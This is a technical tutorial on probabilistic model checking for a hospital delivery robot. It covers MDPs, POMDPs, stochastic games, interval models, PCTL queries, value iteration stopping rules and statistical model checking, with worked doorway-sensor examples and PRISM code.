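To find out when the delivery robot should go, a modeller could replace its fixed rule with a free choice between "go" and "wait". If the state records whether a person is present, the best policy in the MDP is to go exactly when the doorway is empty. This policy achieves safe passage with probability 0.8 and never causes a conflict. No controller using this sensor can match this result, because the policy relies on information that only the ceiling camera captures. An MDP is appropriate when the robot can observe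 everything its decision depends on, as when it chooses between two corridors on an accurate map.

### Open choices on two sides

Suppose the doorway really is empty when the robot sets off. The controller can drive at walking pace or at full speed, and a visitor can step in or stay back. If the visitor steps in, the robot avoids a conflict with probability 0.999 at walking pace and 0.95 at full speed. If the visitor stays back, there is no conflict.

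An MDP puts all four combinations under a single policy. The maximum probability of avoiding a conflict is then 1, because the policy can make the visitor stay back, and the minimum is 0.95, because the policy can make the controller pick full speed. The hospital wants to know the probability that the best controller achieves against the least helpful visitor, which is 0.999.

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there, and probabilities determine what follows. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt et al., 2015) models the controller as one player and its environment as the other, and uses probability to represent unreliable sensors and faulty parts. In its running example, a second robot may get in the way whenever the first one moves east. The first robot has to reach its destination in at most five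 moves on average. If it goes south first, it needs at most 3.5 on average, whatever the second robot does.

Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model checking and strategy synthesis for mobile autonomy*, recommends games for modelling autonomous machines because these machines share their surroundings with people and components whose goals may differ from theirs. One of her examples is a collision involving a Google self-driving car, which the company attributed partly to drivers trying to predict each other's movements. The game's figure holds for any hospital visitor whose possible moves the model includes, but visitors rarely want a collision, so the robot would probably achieve a higher rate in practice.

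### Partial knowledge as a belief

The MDP for "go" or "wait" failed because its policy could use the true state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) prevents this by adding a set of observations and requiring the policy to act the same way after any two histories that contain the same actions and observations.

Such a policy may need memory. In a variant of the grid example, two locations look identical to the robot. A policy that always responds to that view in the same way cannot reach the goal without entering a hazard. A policy that goes east twice and then south can succeed, because the two moves east make it more likely that the robot is in the location where it should go south.

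A belief sums up what the history reveals. It assigns each state the probability that the system is in it, given every action and reading so far. If b is the current belief, the robot takes action a and the sensor returns reading o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Z(o | s′) is the probability of getting reading o in state s′. The sum gives the probability that the system is in s′ after the action, multiplying by Z adjusts this for the reading, and dividing by the total N makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to one.

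At the doorway, the prediction before each reading is 0.2 for "person" and 0.8 for "empty". A "clear" reading multiplies these by 0.05 and 0.9, giving 0.01 and 0.72, which add up to 0.73. The belief that a person is present is then 0.01/0.73, or about 0.014. After a "person" reading, that belief is 0.19/0.27, or about 0.70, so about three in ten alarms are false.

The example treats each attempt as independent, so earlier readings have no effect, but real people linger. Suppose somebody in the doorway is still there at the next reading with probability 0.9, and an empty doorway becomes occupied with probability 0.025. As before, the doorway is occupied a fifth of the time in the long run. But after a "person" reading, the probability that somebody will be there at the next reading is 0.64, and a "clear" reading then lowers it only to 0.09. A robot that sets off on the first "clear" after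 a "person" reading would meet somebody once in 11 departures, compared with once in 73 if attempts were independent.

Combining several frames can cause a similar error. If the sensor's errors are independent, two "clear" readings of the same scene lower the belief to about 0.0008. But if the misses come from a white coat against a white wall, the second frame may repeat the first one's error, and the belief should stay near 0.014. A controller that assumed independence would then underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 18. The model needs a hidden label for "hard to see" so that it no longer treats repeated misses of the same person as independent.

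### What no algorithm can compute

Choosing the best policy for a POMDP can be impossible. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that such planning problems are undecidable when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and there is no fixed time limit, meaning that no program can return the right answer for every model. These problems include deciding whether some policy reaches a target with more than a given probability.

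Approximation does not help in general. No algorithm can reliably tell models whose best probability is above 2/3 from models whose best probability is below 1/3 (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*). But for an ordinary MDP, a program can compute the best probability in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

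This result concerns the search for a best policy, so it does not apply to a finished robot that follows a fixed rule with limited memory. Such a robot and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, even though the robot never learns who was in the doorway. The difficulty also depends on the property. Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability one, and that the best probability of meeting a safety objective can be approximated in every POMDP. "Never enter an occupied doorway" is therefore easier in this respect than "eventually reach the ward".

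One way engineers can still obtain a policy is to set a time limit, which makes the problem decidable but still hard. Every run that reaches the ward within ten minutes also does so within twenty, so lengthening the limit never lowers the probability of success. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) proves that, for the models it studies, the time-limited value of a policy converges to its unlimited value. The time-limited value is therefore a safe underestimate, but the undecidability result implies that no general method can compute how far it is below the true value.

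Another way is to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability. PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers, do this by replacing the infinite set of beliefs with a finite selection or by cutting off the exploration. If the lower bound is 0.96 and the hospital requires at least 0.95, the system meets the requirement whatever the upper bound is. If the requirement lies between the bounds, the engineer can refine the selection and try again, though in general the bounds are not guaranteed to meet. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) presents an algorithm that explores beliefs in a series of trials and tightens both bounds as it goes.

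Some tools limit the policy's memory instead, which simplifies the search but may exclude the best policy. Planning researchers often give later events less weight, or discount them, which makes approximation possible. Discounting is a poor fit for a safety requirement, because a conflict on the tenth delivery is as bad as one on the first.

Fijalkow and colleagues restrict the model to posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once the state is known, it therefore stays known. For these models, their algorithm approximates the maximum probability of reaching a target to any required precision. The restriction allows for a brake pad of unknown condition, as long as the condition stays the same during the run and the sensors reveal everything else. It excludes a visitor who comes and goes behind a half-open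 door, because the sensors may not show whether the visitor is there.

### Rates known only within an interval

The models so far use a miss rate of exactly 0.05. Suppose this figure comes from a test in which the sensor missed a person in 5 of 100 trials. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate from k misses in n trials. The lower end is the 2.5% point of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, and the upper end is the 97.5% point of a Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 5 misses in 100 trials, the interval is about 0.016 to 0.113.

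Scarbro and Mangal choose this method over the narrower Wilson interval because it produces intervals that contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the sample size. Wilson intervals can contain the true rate less often than stated, especially when that rate is near zero or one, and a good sensor has a miss rate near zero.

With a miss rate of m, the conflict probability per attempt is 0.2m, so its interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.023. If the hospital allows at most 0.02, the single estimate of 0.01 is well below the limit, but the interval includes values above it. With 50 misses in 1,000 trials, the miss rate would lie between about 0.037 and 0.065, and the conflict probability would be at most 0.013, which is within the limit. No misses in 100 trials would still leave an upper bound of 0.036 on the miss rate.

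Each additional estimated rate adds another chance of error. If the false-alarm rate also has a 95% interval, the probability that both intervals contain their true rates is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. A team that wants 95% overall can compute each interval at 97.5%, which makes both wider.

An interval MDP sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every transition, and covers all MDPs whose probabilities lie within those bounds. A robust analysis finds the policy with the best guaranteed result, assuming that an opponent, usually called "nature", picks the worst probabilities in the intervals. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an interval may be wide because many detailed states were merged into one, rather than because data is lacking. Further testing would not narrow such an interval.

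Their definition of an interval MDP requires every possible transition to have a lower bound above zero. In the doorway example, a robot that keeps making deliveries forever will eventually have a conflict with probability one if its miss rate is positive, however small, but will never have one if the rate is exactly zero. A test without misses gives a lower bound of zero, so the modeller needs either a method that can handle a zero lower bound or a time limit.

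Intervals give overly cautious results when the same unknown rate appears in several places. Suppose between 30% and 70% of visitors keep left, and a robot can pass one corner only if the visitor there keeps left and the next only if another visitor keeps right. If p is the share who keep left, the robot passes both corners with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.21. An interval model with separate bounds at each corner allows a probability as low as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, although no single value of p in the range produces that. Mertens and colleagues describe a parametric model, which avoids this overly low bound by using the same value of p everywhere, but verifying such a model for all values of its parameters is much harder.

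Letting nature choose again at every step often doesn't change the result, though. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that if every state and action has its own separate intervals and the policy can observe the state, the best guaranteed value is the same whether nature chooses once or repeatedly. The proof considers the case where neither the policy nor nature has memory. In partially observable models the two assumptions can give different answers, so anyone reporting on such a model should state which one they used.

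Intervals and hidden states occur together in robust POMDPs. The version in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) has intervals on the transitions, while Scarbro and Mangal put them on the readings. The history then leads to a whole set of beliefs. In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example there are two states, and the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

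0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.87. Their program, called a shield, blocks any action that might not be safe enough under some belief in the set. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the required probability is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A calculation from the midpoints of the intervals would give a belief of 0.73 and let it through.

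The exact set of beliefs becomes exponentially more complicated with each reading, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape. This shape contains every possible belief and some impossible ones, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary. Even with this simplification, the method was practical only for the smaller models in their tests. A version that samples beliefs needs less computation and can handle larger models, but it lacks the same guarantee.

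### Choosing a model

The complexities in the table are for checking simple properties such as reaching a target. A full LTL formula is harder to check, and for MDPs the time can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

| Model | Uncertainty it captures | Cost of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | known probabilities, with every decision fixed | polynomial |
| MDP | known probabilities and open choices on one side | polynomial |
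| Interval MDP | an MDP whose probabilities are known only within separate intervals | polynomial |
| Stochastic game | known probabilities and open choices on two opposing sides | in NP ∩ coNP |
| POMDP | an MDP whose true state is hidden from the policy | PSPACE-complete with a time limit, undecidable without one |

NP ∩ coNP means that either answer has a short proof that is quick to check, but nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for these games. Dräger and colleagues nevertheless describe the usual iterative methods as efficient in practice. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still, and the known algorithms for them can take exponential time. The entry for interval MDPs is based on results for discounted rewards that Suilen and colleagues collect. They say that adapting these results to reaching a target is usually straightforward. If the unknown rates depend on one another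 across states, the problem becomes NP-hard.

The finished delivery robot follows a fixed rule, so a Markov chain with an interval for the miss rate is enough to model it. A designer who wants to know how many "clear" readings the robot should wait for needs a POMDP, or at least a short list of rules to compare as Markov chains. If visitors may dart in front of the robot and its speed has yet to be chosen, a game is the natural model.

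When it is unclear whether a branch's probability is justified, the modeller can leave the probability unspecified and check whether the conclusion changes. For example, if nobody has counted how often the doorway is occupied, the worst case is that somebody is always there, and the conflict probability per attempt equals the miss rate, 0.05. This is acceptable if the hospital allows 0.1, but if it allows only 0.02, it has to measure how often people stand in the doorway.

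## Computing the probability that a requirement is met

The robot may try up to three times on each delivery, so the hospital needs the probability that a whole delivery goes well. A single attempt ends in safe passage with probability 0.72, in conflict with probability 0.01 and in waiting with probability 0.27. To compute the probability for a whole delivery from these figures, we need a notation to express the question and an algorithm to answer it.

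### Asking for a probability

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the logic that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994 and that Bianco and de Alfaro extended to MDPs a year later. Its central operator, P, goes around a condition on runs. For example,

P≥0.95 [ ¬conflict U passed ]

asks whether the robot gets through the doorway, with no conflict before that, with probability at least 0.95. The answer to this threshold question is yes or no. Writing P=? instead of P≥0.95 asks for the probability itself. The number is usually worth having, because 0.951 and 0.9999 both pass the threshold.

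"Until" can have a step limit, so ¬conflict U≤100 passed allows at most 100 steps to reach passed. Formulas can also be nested. For example, P≥0.95 [ F P≥0.99 [ F charger ] ] requires that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches a state from which it gets back to its charger with probability at least 0.99.

Pure PCTL needs a P directly around each temporal operator, so it cannot express A₃, the three-attempts formula with one "until" inside another. PRISM also accepts LTL formulas inside P. To check one, it builds an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels and tracks what the rest of the run must satisfy, and combines it with the model. For A₃, the automaton mainly counts failed attempts.

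Verifying an MDP against a probability threshold means checking that every policy meets it. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* gives the example P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] for its grid robot, which holds only if the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8 under all policies. A tool can check this by computing the minimum probability, written Pmin=?. For an upper limit, such as P≤0.02 [ F conflict ], it computes the maximum, Pmax=?. A designer looking for a controller needs only one policy that meets the threshold, so the tool computes the maximum for a lower limit and the minimum for an upper limit. "P≥0.8 holds" therefore means that every policy meets the threshold if the tool was verifying a model, but only that some policy does if it was searching for one.

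### From single steps to whole runs

Let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s satisfies φ U ψ. There are three cases:

- If ψ is true in s, then x(s) = 1.
- If neither φ nor ψ is true in s, then x(s) = 0.
- If φ is true in s and ψ is not, then x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), where the sum covers all next states s′.

In the third case, the run still has to reach a state where ψ is true, and it moves next to s′ with probability P(s, s′). Because φ is true in s, the run satisfies the formula exactly when the rest of it, starting from s′, does. In a Markov chain, the probability that the rest satisfies the formula depends only on s′, so it is x(s′).

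For the doorway, φ is "no conflict" and ψ is "passed". Call a delivery a safe arrival if one of its attempts ends in safe passage, and let xₙ be the probability of a safe arrival with n attempts left. A robot with no attempts left stays in the corridor, so x₀ = 0. Then

- x₁ = 0.72 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.72
- x₂ = 0.72 + 0.27 × 0.72 = 0.9144
- x₃ = 0.72 + 0.27 × 0.9144 ≈ 0.967

This is the same as 0.72 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.0729), since the robot makes a second attempt with probability 0.27 and a third with probability 0.27² = 0.0729. A delivery ends in conflict with probability 0.01 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.0729) ≈ 0.013, and the robot is still waiting after three attempts with probability 0.27³ ≈ 0.020. The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to one.

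In PRISM's input language, the model looks like this:

```
dtmc
module doorway
  left : [0..3] init 3;   // attempts left
  out  : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 waiting, 1 passed, 2 conflict
  [] out=0 & left>0 -> 0.72:(out'=1) + 0.01:(out'=2) + 0.27:(left'=left-1);
  [] out>0 | left=0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first word declares a Markov chain. Each command has a condition before the arrow and the possible updates, with their probabilities, after it. The last command keeps a finished delivery in its final state. The model has ten reachable states, and the query P=? [ F out=1 ] returns 0.967. The shorter formula is enough because a conflict ends the delivery in this model.

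PRISM's logic also has an operator, R, for expected amounts, such as seconds or battery charge. With a reward of 1 for each attempt, R gives the average number of attempts, which for the doorway is 1 + 0.27 + 0.0729, or about 1.34.

Larger models contain loops, so no fixed order of substitution works. The equations may also have several solutions. For example, in the state with no attempts left, the third case becomes x = x, which every number satisfies. The smallest solution always gives the correct probabilities. Value iteration finds this solution by assigning 1 to the states where ψ is true and 0 to all others, then repeatedly applying the three cases to every state. After n rounds, each value is the probability of satisfying the formula within n steps, so the values can only rise towards the true ones. For an MDP, the algorithm evaluates the third case for every action and keeps the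 largest or smallest result. The corresponding actions give the best or worst policy.

### Carrying the miss-rate interval through

All of this used a miss rate of exactly 0.05, but 5 misses in 100 trials only place the rate between about 0.016 and 0.113. With a miss rate of m, an attempt ends in conflict with probability 0.2m and in waiting with probability w = 0.28 − 0.2m. The conflict probability for a delivery is then

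0.2m × (1 + w + w²)

which rises with m across the whole interval. Putting in the two ends gives a conflict probability between about 0.004 and 0.030, and the probability of a safe arrival lies between about 0.953 and 0.974.

The requirement P≥0.95 [ ¬conflict U passed ] holds throughout the interval. If the hospital allows a conflict on at most 2% of deliveries, the verdict is undecided, because 0.02 lies inside the interval. With 50 misses in 1,000 trials, the conflict probability would be at most about 0.017, and the 2% requirement would hold. Both conclusions have the 95% confidence of the sensor test and assume that the other rates are exact.

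For a model too large for a formula in m, a tool can run value iteration on an interval MDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a version that uses, in every round and for every action, the probabilities within the intervals that give the lowest expected value. The standard way to find them is to give each successor its lower bound and then assign the remaining probability, starting with the worst successor. At the doorway, the lower bounds are 0.72 for passage, 0.0033 for conflict and 0.2574 for waiting. The remaining 0.0193 all goes to conflict, raising its probability to 0.0226. The highest miss rate gives the same probabilities, and since that rate is worst at every attempt, allowing the probabilities to vary between attempts does not change the result here.

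### The maximum or the minimum

Which figure to report depends not only on who settles the open choices but also on whether the event is welcome.

| Who settles the open choices | Good event, such as arrival | Bad event, such as conflict |
|---|---|---|
| the designer, who can still pick the controller | maximum | minimum |
| visitors, other machines, or nobody yet | minimum | maximum |

In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) call the lower row the standard assumption in verification, where the aim is to show that even the maximum probability of unsafe behaviour is below a threshold. The upper row needs care, because minimising only the probability of conflict again favours a robot that never moves.

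If the designer settles some choices and visitors settle others, neither row fits and the model should be a game. Modellers sometimes avoid the game by removing one side's choices. In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues studied a drone that searches a grid for objects and carries them to a depot. While the drone's controller was fixed, they left the time each action takes as an unresolved choice. They removed these timing choices when they began to optimise the controller, because a single policy would otherwise have controlled both the drone and its surroundings, and the tools for games could not handle models of that size. The resulting controllers are optimal for the timings in the model, but are not guaranteed to be optimal for others.

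### A policy that sees too much

If the MDP's state records whether a person is in the doorway, the maximum probability of a safe arrival with three attempts is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, with no conflicts, because the policy fails only if somebody is there all three times. As with a single attempt, no controller using this sensor can match this result.

PRISM gives no warning because 0.992 is the correct answer for the model. The robot's perfect score on conflicts, despite its imperfect sensor, is the clue that something is wrong.

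A POMDP would fix this, but a simpler fix works when a few values can summarise the readings so far. At this doorway the attempts are independent, so only the current reading matters. The modeller can put the reading into the state and leave the person out, so that the policy can use only what the robot knows. The probability that going leads to conflict is then the belief that a person is present, which is 0.014 after a "clear" reading and 0.70 after a "person" reading.

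The maximum in this model is 0.973, still slightly above the 0.967 of the fixed rule. The policy that achieves it goes on the third attempt even if the sensor reports a person, because waiting would certainly end in failure and going succeeds about three times in ten. This raises the conflict probability for a delivery from 0.013 to 0.027. The formula ¬conflict U passed counts a conflict and a missed delivery as equally bad, so the optimiser will increase conflicts if that reduces missed deliveries by more. Preventing this requires a second objective that limits conflicts.

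The designer would notice the problem by running a second query on the same policy. *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis*, by Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues, describes how PRISM can export an optimal policy as a list of actions and read it back in as a Markov chain. The designer can then run any other query, including P=? [ F conflict ], on exactly that controller.

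Giaquinta and colleagues modelled a drone searching a grid for two objects. To keep the first models small, they fixed the objects' positions, analysed each of the 378 possible placements separately, and averaged the results. This is sound for a controller that sweeps the grid in a fixed order, because it does not use the positions. But when the model could choose the search path, the best policy was to fly straight to the objects, whose positions the drone was not supposed to know. They tried a POMDP, but PRISM's prototype support for POMDPs did not scale. They then had the state record which cells the drone had already searched, and set the probability of finding an object in a new cell to the number of objects left divided by the number of unsearched cells.

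Another experiment in the same study may contain a milder form of the error. The drone swept the grid in a fixed order but could choose when to recharge, and the policy was optimised separately for each placement of the objects. For one placement, optimisation cut the expected mission time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. Part of this gain may come from timing recharges to suit objects the drone has not yet found, because each policy was optimised for a known placement.

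### Knowing when to stop

For a property with a limit, value iteration needs a fixed number of rounds. A limit of three attempts takes three rounds, and the result is exact apart from rounding. Without a limit, value iteration approaches the true probability but generally never reaches it, so the program has to decide when to stop. It usually stops when a round changes the values by less than a set tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in most tools. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that this tolerance generally has no formal relation to the remaining error.

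The error can be very large. Suppose a robot makes deliveries until it either has a conflict or retires without one. Each delivery ends in a conflict with probability 0.0000005 and in retirement with the same probability, so the probability of a conflict before retirement is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and moves to 0.0000005 in the first round. That change is below 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports 0.0000005 instead of 0.5. Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but the program would still stop after about 693,000 rounds with an answer of 0.25.

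Since the values rise from below, stopping early always makes the probability too low. This is cautious for the probability of arrival but dangerous for the probability of conflict. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that ordinary value iteration gets within the requested error on most case studies, though researchers have found failures in both realistic and contrived models. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a reliable stopping rule even for simple reachability until a few years earlier, and every tool used a best-effort rule.

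Interval iteration supplies such a rule by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and comes down. The true probability always lies between the two. For a robot that may keep trying at the doorway for as long as it likes, both sequences apply x ← 0.72 + 0.27x:

| Round | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7200 | 0.9900 | 0.2700 |
| 2 | 0.9144 | 0.9873 | 0.0729 |
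| 3 | 0.9669 | 0.9866 | 0.0197 |
| 4 | 0.9811 | 0.9864 | 0.0053 |

The true value is 0.72/0.73, or about 0.9863. A program that stops after the fourth round and reports the midpoint is off by at most half the gap, or 0.0027. For the retiring robot, the gap would still be almost 1 after the first round, so the program would continue.

The upper sequence can get stuck when a policy can go round in circles. Suppose the robot can move between the corridor and a side bay as often as it likes. Both states start with an upper value of 1, and neither value ever falls, because in each round the best action in either state appears to be moving to the other. Yet circling gets the robot no closer to the ward. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) illustrates this with two states that depend on each other in the same way. The remedy is to merge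 such a group of states, called an end component, into one state that keeps only the actions leading out of the group, so that its value depends only on those actions.

Merging takes extra memory, which is often scarce when the model is large. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore propose a method that runs ordinary value iteration first, guesses an upper value a little above the result, and tests the guess with further rounds. If a round raises none of the guessed values, they are true upper bounds. In their small example the correct answer is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, ordinary value iteration stops at 0.42, which is 0.08 too low. The method guesses 0.47 and rejects it because the next round raises it to 0.476. After more rounds with a smaller tolerance, it guesses 0.524, and the bound is confirmed when this value falls to 0.519.

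An engineer who needs a figure for an assessor should switch on one of these sound methods and report both bounds. Storm can also compute with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors too, but this takes too long on larger models.

### Estimating the probability by simulation

Value iteration has to store a value for every state. Statistical model checking avoids this by simulating many random runs of the model and counting how many satisfy the property. It needs to hold only the current run in memory, and the number of runs required does not depend on the number of states.

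For a chosen error ε and confidence 1 − δ, Hoeffding's bound (for yes-or-no outcomes also called Okamoto's bound) gives a sufficient number of runs:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) takes 18,445 runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. Here, 95% confidence means that if a team repeated the whole analysis many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true probability.

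Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against Hoeffding's bound for probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval, already used for the sensor's miss rate, needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error and confidence. It is also narrower near 0 and 1. If 248 of 18,445 simulated deliveries end in conflict, the conflict probability is between 0.003 and 0.023 by Hoeffding's bound, and between about 0.012 and 0.015 by Clopper–Pearson.

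Many tools compute confidence intervals that miss the true probability more often than their stated error rate. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, has zero width when no simulated run fails. With a true conflict probability of 0.013, about a quarter of batches of 100 runs contain no conflict, and this method would then report a risk of zero with no uncertainty. Another faulty method is to check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Batches that happen to start with few failures give narrow intervals early, so this method stops on misleading samples too often.

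Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities. When the user sets the error, only two of ten did, and both used the wasteful bound. PRISM's simulator used an unsound interval in both settings. SMC Storm, a simulation tool built on Storm, used a method that appears reliable in experiments but lacks a complete proof. These defaults date from 2024, so a user should check the current documentation, or take the raw counts and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval separately, with the number of runs fixed in advance.

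Averages are harder to estimate by simulation than probabilities, because one rare run can account for most of the average. In an example where an outcome with a chance of about one in 1,000 dominates the average, Budde and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals computed from 500 runs contained the true value only 39% of the time, because most batches of runs never included the rare outcome. A sound interval requires a known upper limit on the value of a single run, which can be obtained by limiting the number of steps.

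### Rare events

An estimate with an absolute error of 0.01 gives little information about a conflict probability of 0.013, and none about the probability of an injury that happens on one delivery in a million. A batch of 18,445 runs would contain no such injury 98% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million, a team would need about three million simulated deliveries without an injury. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of its value would take several hundred million.

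Exhaustive analysis handles small probabilities better than simulation does, because value iteration calculates them instead of waiting for rare events to occur. It still needs a small relative error, as the retiring robot showed, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that safety analyses can require a lot of computation when probabilities are very low or the system has many parts. Simulation can also use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more frequent in the simulated runs and corrects for this in the count. Choosing the correction well requires some understanding of how the event happens. When a probability is this small, an error in the model's inputs can easily be larger than any error in the computation.

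### Simulating a model with open choices

A simulator has to select an option at every unresolved choice. Under one common convention, which Budde and colleagues use in their experiments, it selects each option with equal probability. The result then describes the system under this random policy, not in the best or worst case.

In the doorway game, the robot chooses its speed and a visitor steps in or stays back. If both decide by coin toss, the average probability of conflict is about 0.013. The worst case is 0.05, and the best controller achieves 0.001 against the least helpful visitor. Simulating more runs would not bring the average closer to either figure.

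The simplest solution is to fix every choice before simulating, which is natural for a finished robot with a fixed rule. Otherwise, there are two main approaches. The first estimates each transition probability separately. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which samples each action in each state, computes a confidence interval for every transition probability, and analyses the resulting interval MDP. The allowed error probability must be divided among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions and 95% overall confidence, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.00005, and estimating one transition probability to within 0.01 then takes about 53,000 samples by Hoeffding's bound. The method also loses the main advantage of simulation, because it has to store the model.

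The other approach searches for the policy with the highest or lowest probability of meeting the requirement by using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this on ten randomly generated MDPs and some variants of a dice example. The algorithms were given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Every test returned the correct answer, although the permitted error rate was 5%, which suggests that the method takes more samples than it needs. The examples were small enough for PRISM to compute reference values, so they do not show how well the search works on models that can only be analysed by simulation.

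### When the model outgrows the computer

Each variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. A robot with 100 positions, 50 battery levels, three attempts, a good or worn brake and a doorway that is empty or occupied has up to 60,000 states. Two such robots with separate doorways have up to 3.6 billion states together.

The drone study by Giaquinta and colleagues shows how quickly the number of states becomes a problem. With one object on a 4 × 4 grid, the model had 403,298 states, and PRISM took 1.2 seconds to find the minimum expected mission time. With two objects on a 6 × 4 grid, the model had 149,723,921 states, and PRISM took 514.5 seconds. The second model had one more object and 50% more grid cells, but about 370 times as many states, and it took more than 400 times as long to solve. It also had a bigger battery, which adds states.

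Careful modelling can reduce the number of states. The team modelled the drone's flight home as a single step with the right time and battery use, and excluded moves that would leave too little battery to reach the base. For two objects on a 5 × 4 grid, these changes cut the model from 24.3 million to 11.8 million states. Tools can also compress a very regular model by storing it as a decision diagram, which saves repeated parts only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states. Compression may help less for a hospital with furniture, pets and visitors, which is less regular than a protocol.

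Automatic translation tends to make models larger. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025), a program generated the PRISM model from a diagram of the robot's software. The model was larger than expected because it included every interaction between the controllers as well as the behaviour the team wanted to study.

Teams that write the model by hand usually keep it coarse. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models an inspection robot as a Markov chain in PRISM with only four waypoints. On each move, the robot uses battery charge, has some probability of straying into a forbidden zone, and may detect radiation. A second module switches between three safety modes. The team used PRISM for the uncertain events and checked the detailed logic and timing with a separate, non-probabilistic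 tool. This division keeps each model manageable, but somebody has to make sure the two models describe the same robot.

Using simulation, another team kept much more of the software in its model. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates robot programs built on ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, into a network of MDPs for SMC Storm. In the case study, 14 state machines modelled an assembly robot that may drop the block it is carrying. The requirement was that the robot either finishes the move or, if it aborts, starts its recovery routine in time.

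SMC Storm took less than a second to estimate the probability that the requirement was met at 0.499, with 95% confidence and an error of 0.01. In the model, the block falls half the time, so the robot was failing almost every time it dropped the block. The recorded runs showed that the program checked whether the block had fallen only before the robot started to move. After the team replaced one node in the program with a version that keeps checking during the movement, the probability rose to 1.

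The second result is good evidence that the repair worked, but not proof. An estimate of 1 with an error of 0.01 is consistent with a failure in up to one attempt in a hundred, and Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can miss rare cases. Before the repair, half of the runs failed, so a few dozen runs would have exposed the fault. The 50% drop rate was a modelling choice, so the 0.499 result is useful for finding the fault but does not measure how often a real robot would fail.

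They also compared their tool with BehaVerify, an exhaustive checker, on a robot that must reach random goals on a grid. BehaVerify was faster up to a grid size of 110. Beyond that, simulation was faster because its running time grew linearly, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. For small models, exhaustive analysis can therefore be both faster and more certain than simulation.

Deadlines in seconds also make the model grow, because clocks take continuous values that a tool has to group into regions. PRISM's most capable method for such models splits the regions and rebuilds the affected transitions until the bounds on the probability are tight enough. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (Bryce, Musliner and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps each state whole, attaches a table of bounds for different parts of its region, and concentrates the search on behaviour that matters for the property.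 This was up to 108 times faster than PRISM's method on a set of standard benchmarks. For one network protocol, the search needed 37 nodes, while PRISM's method built 86,380 abstract states in 73 rounds of refinement. The benchmarks are communication protocols, so the gain for a robot with a delivery deadline is still unknown.

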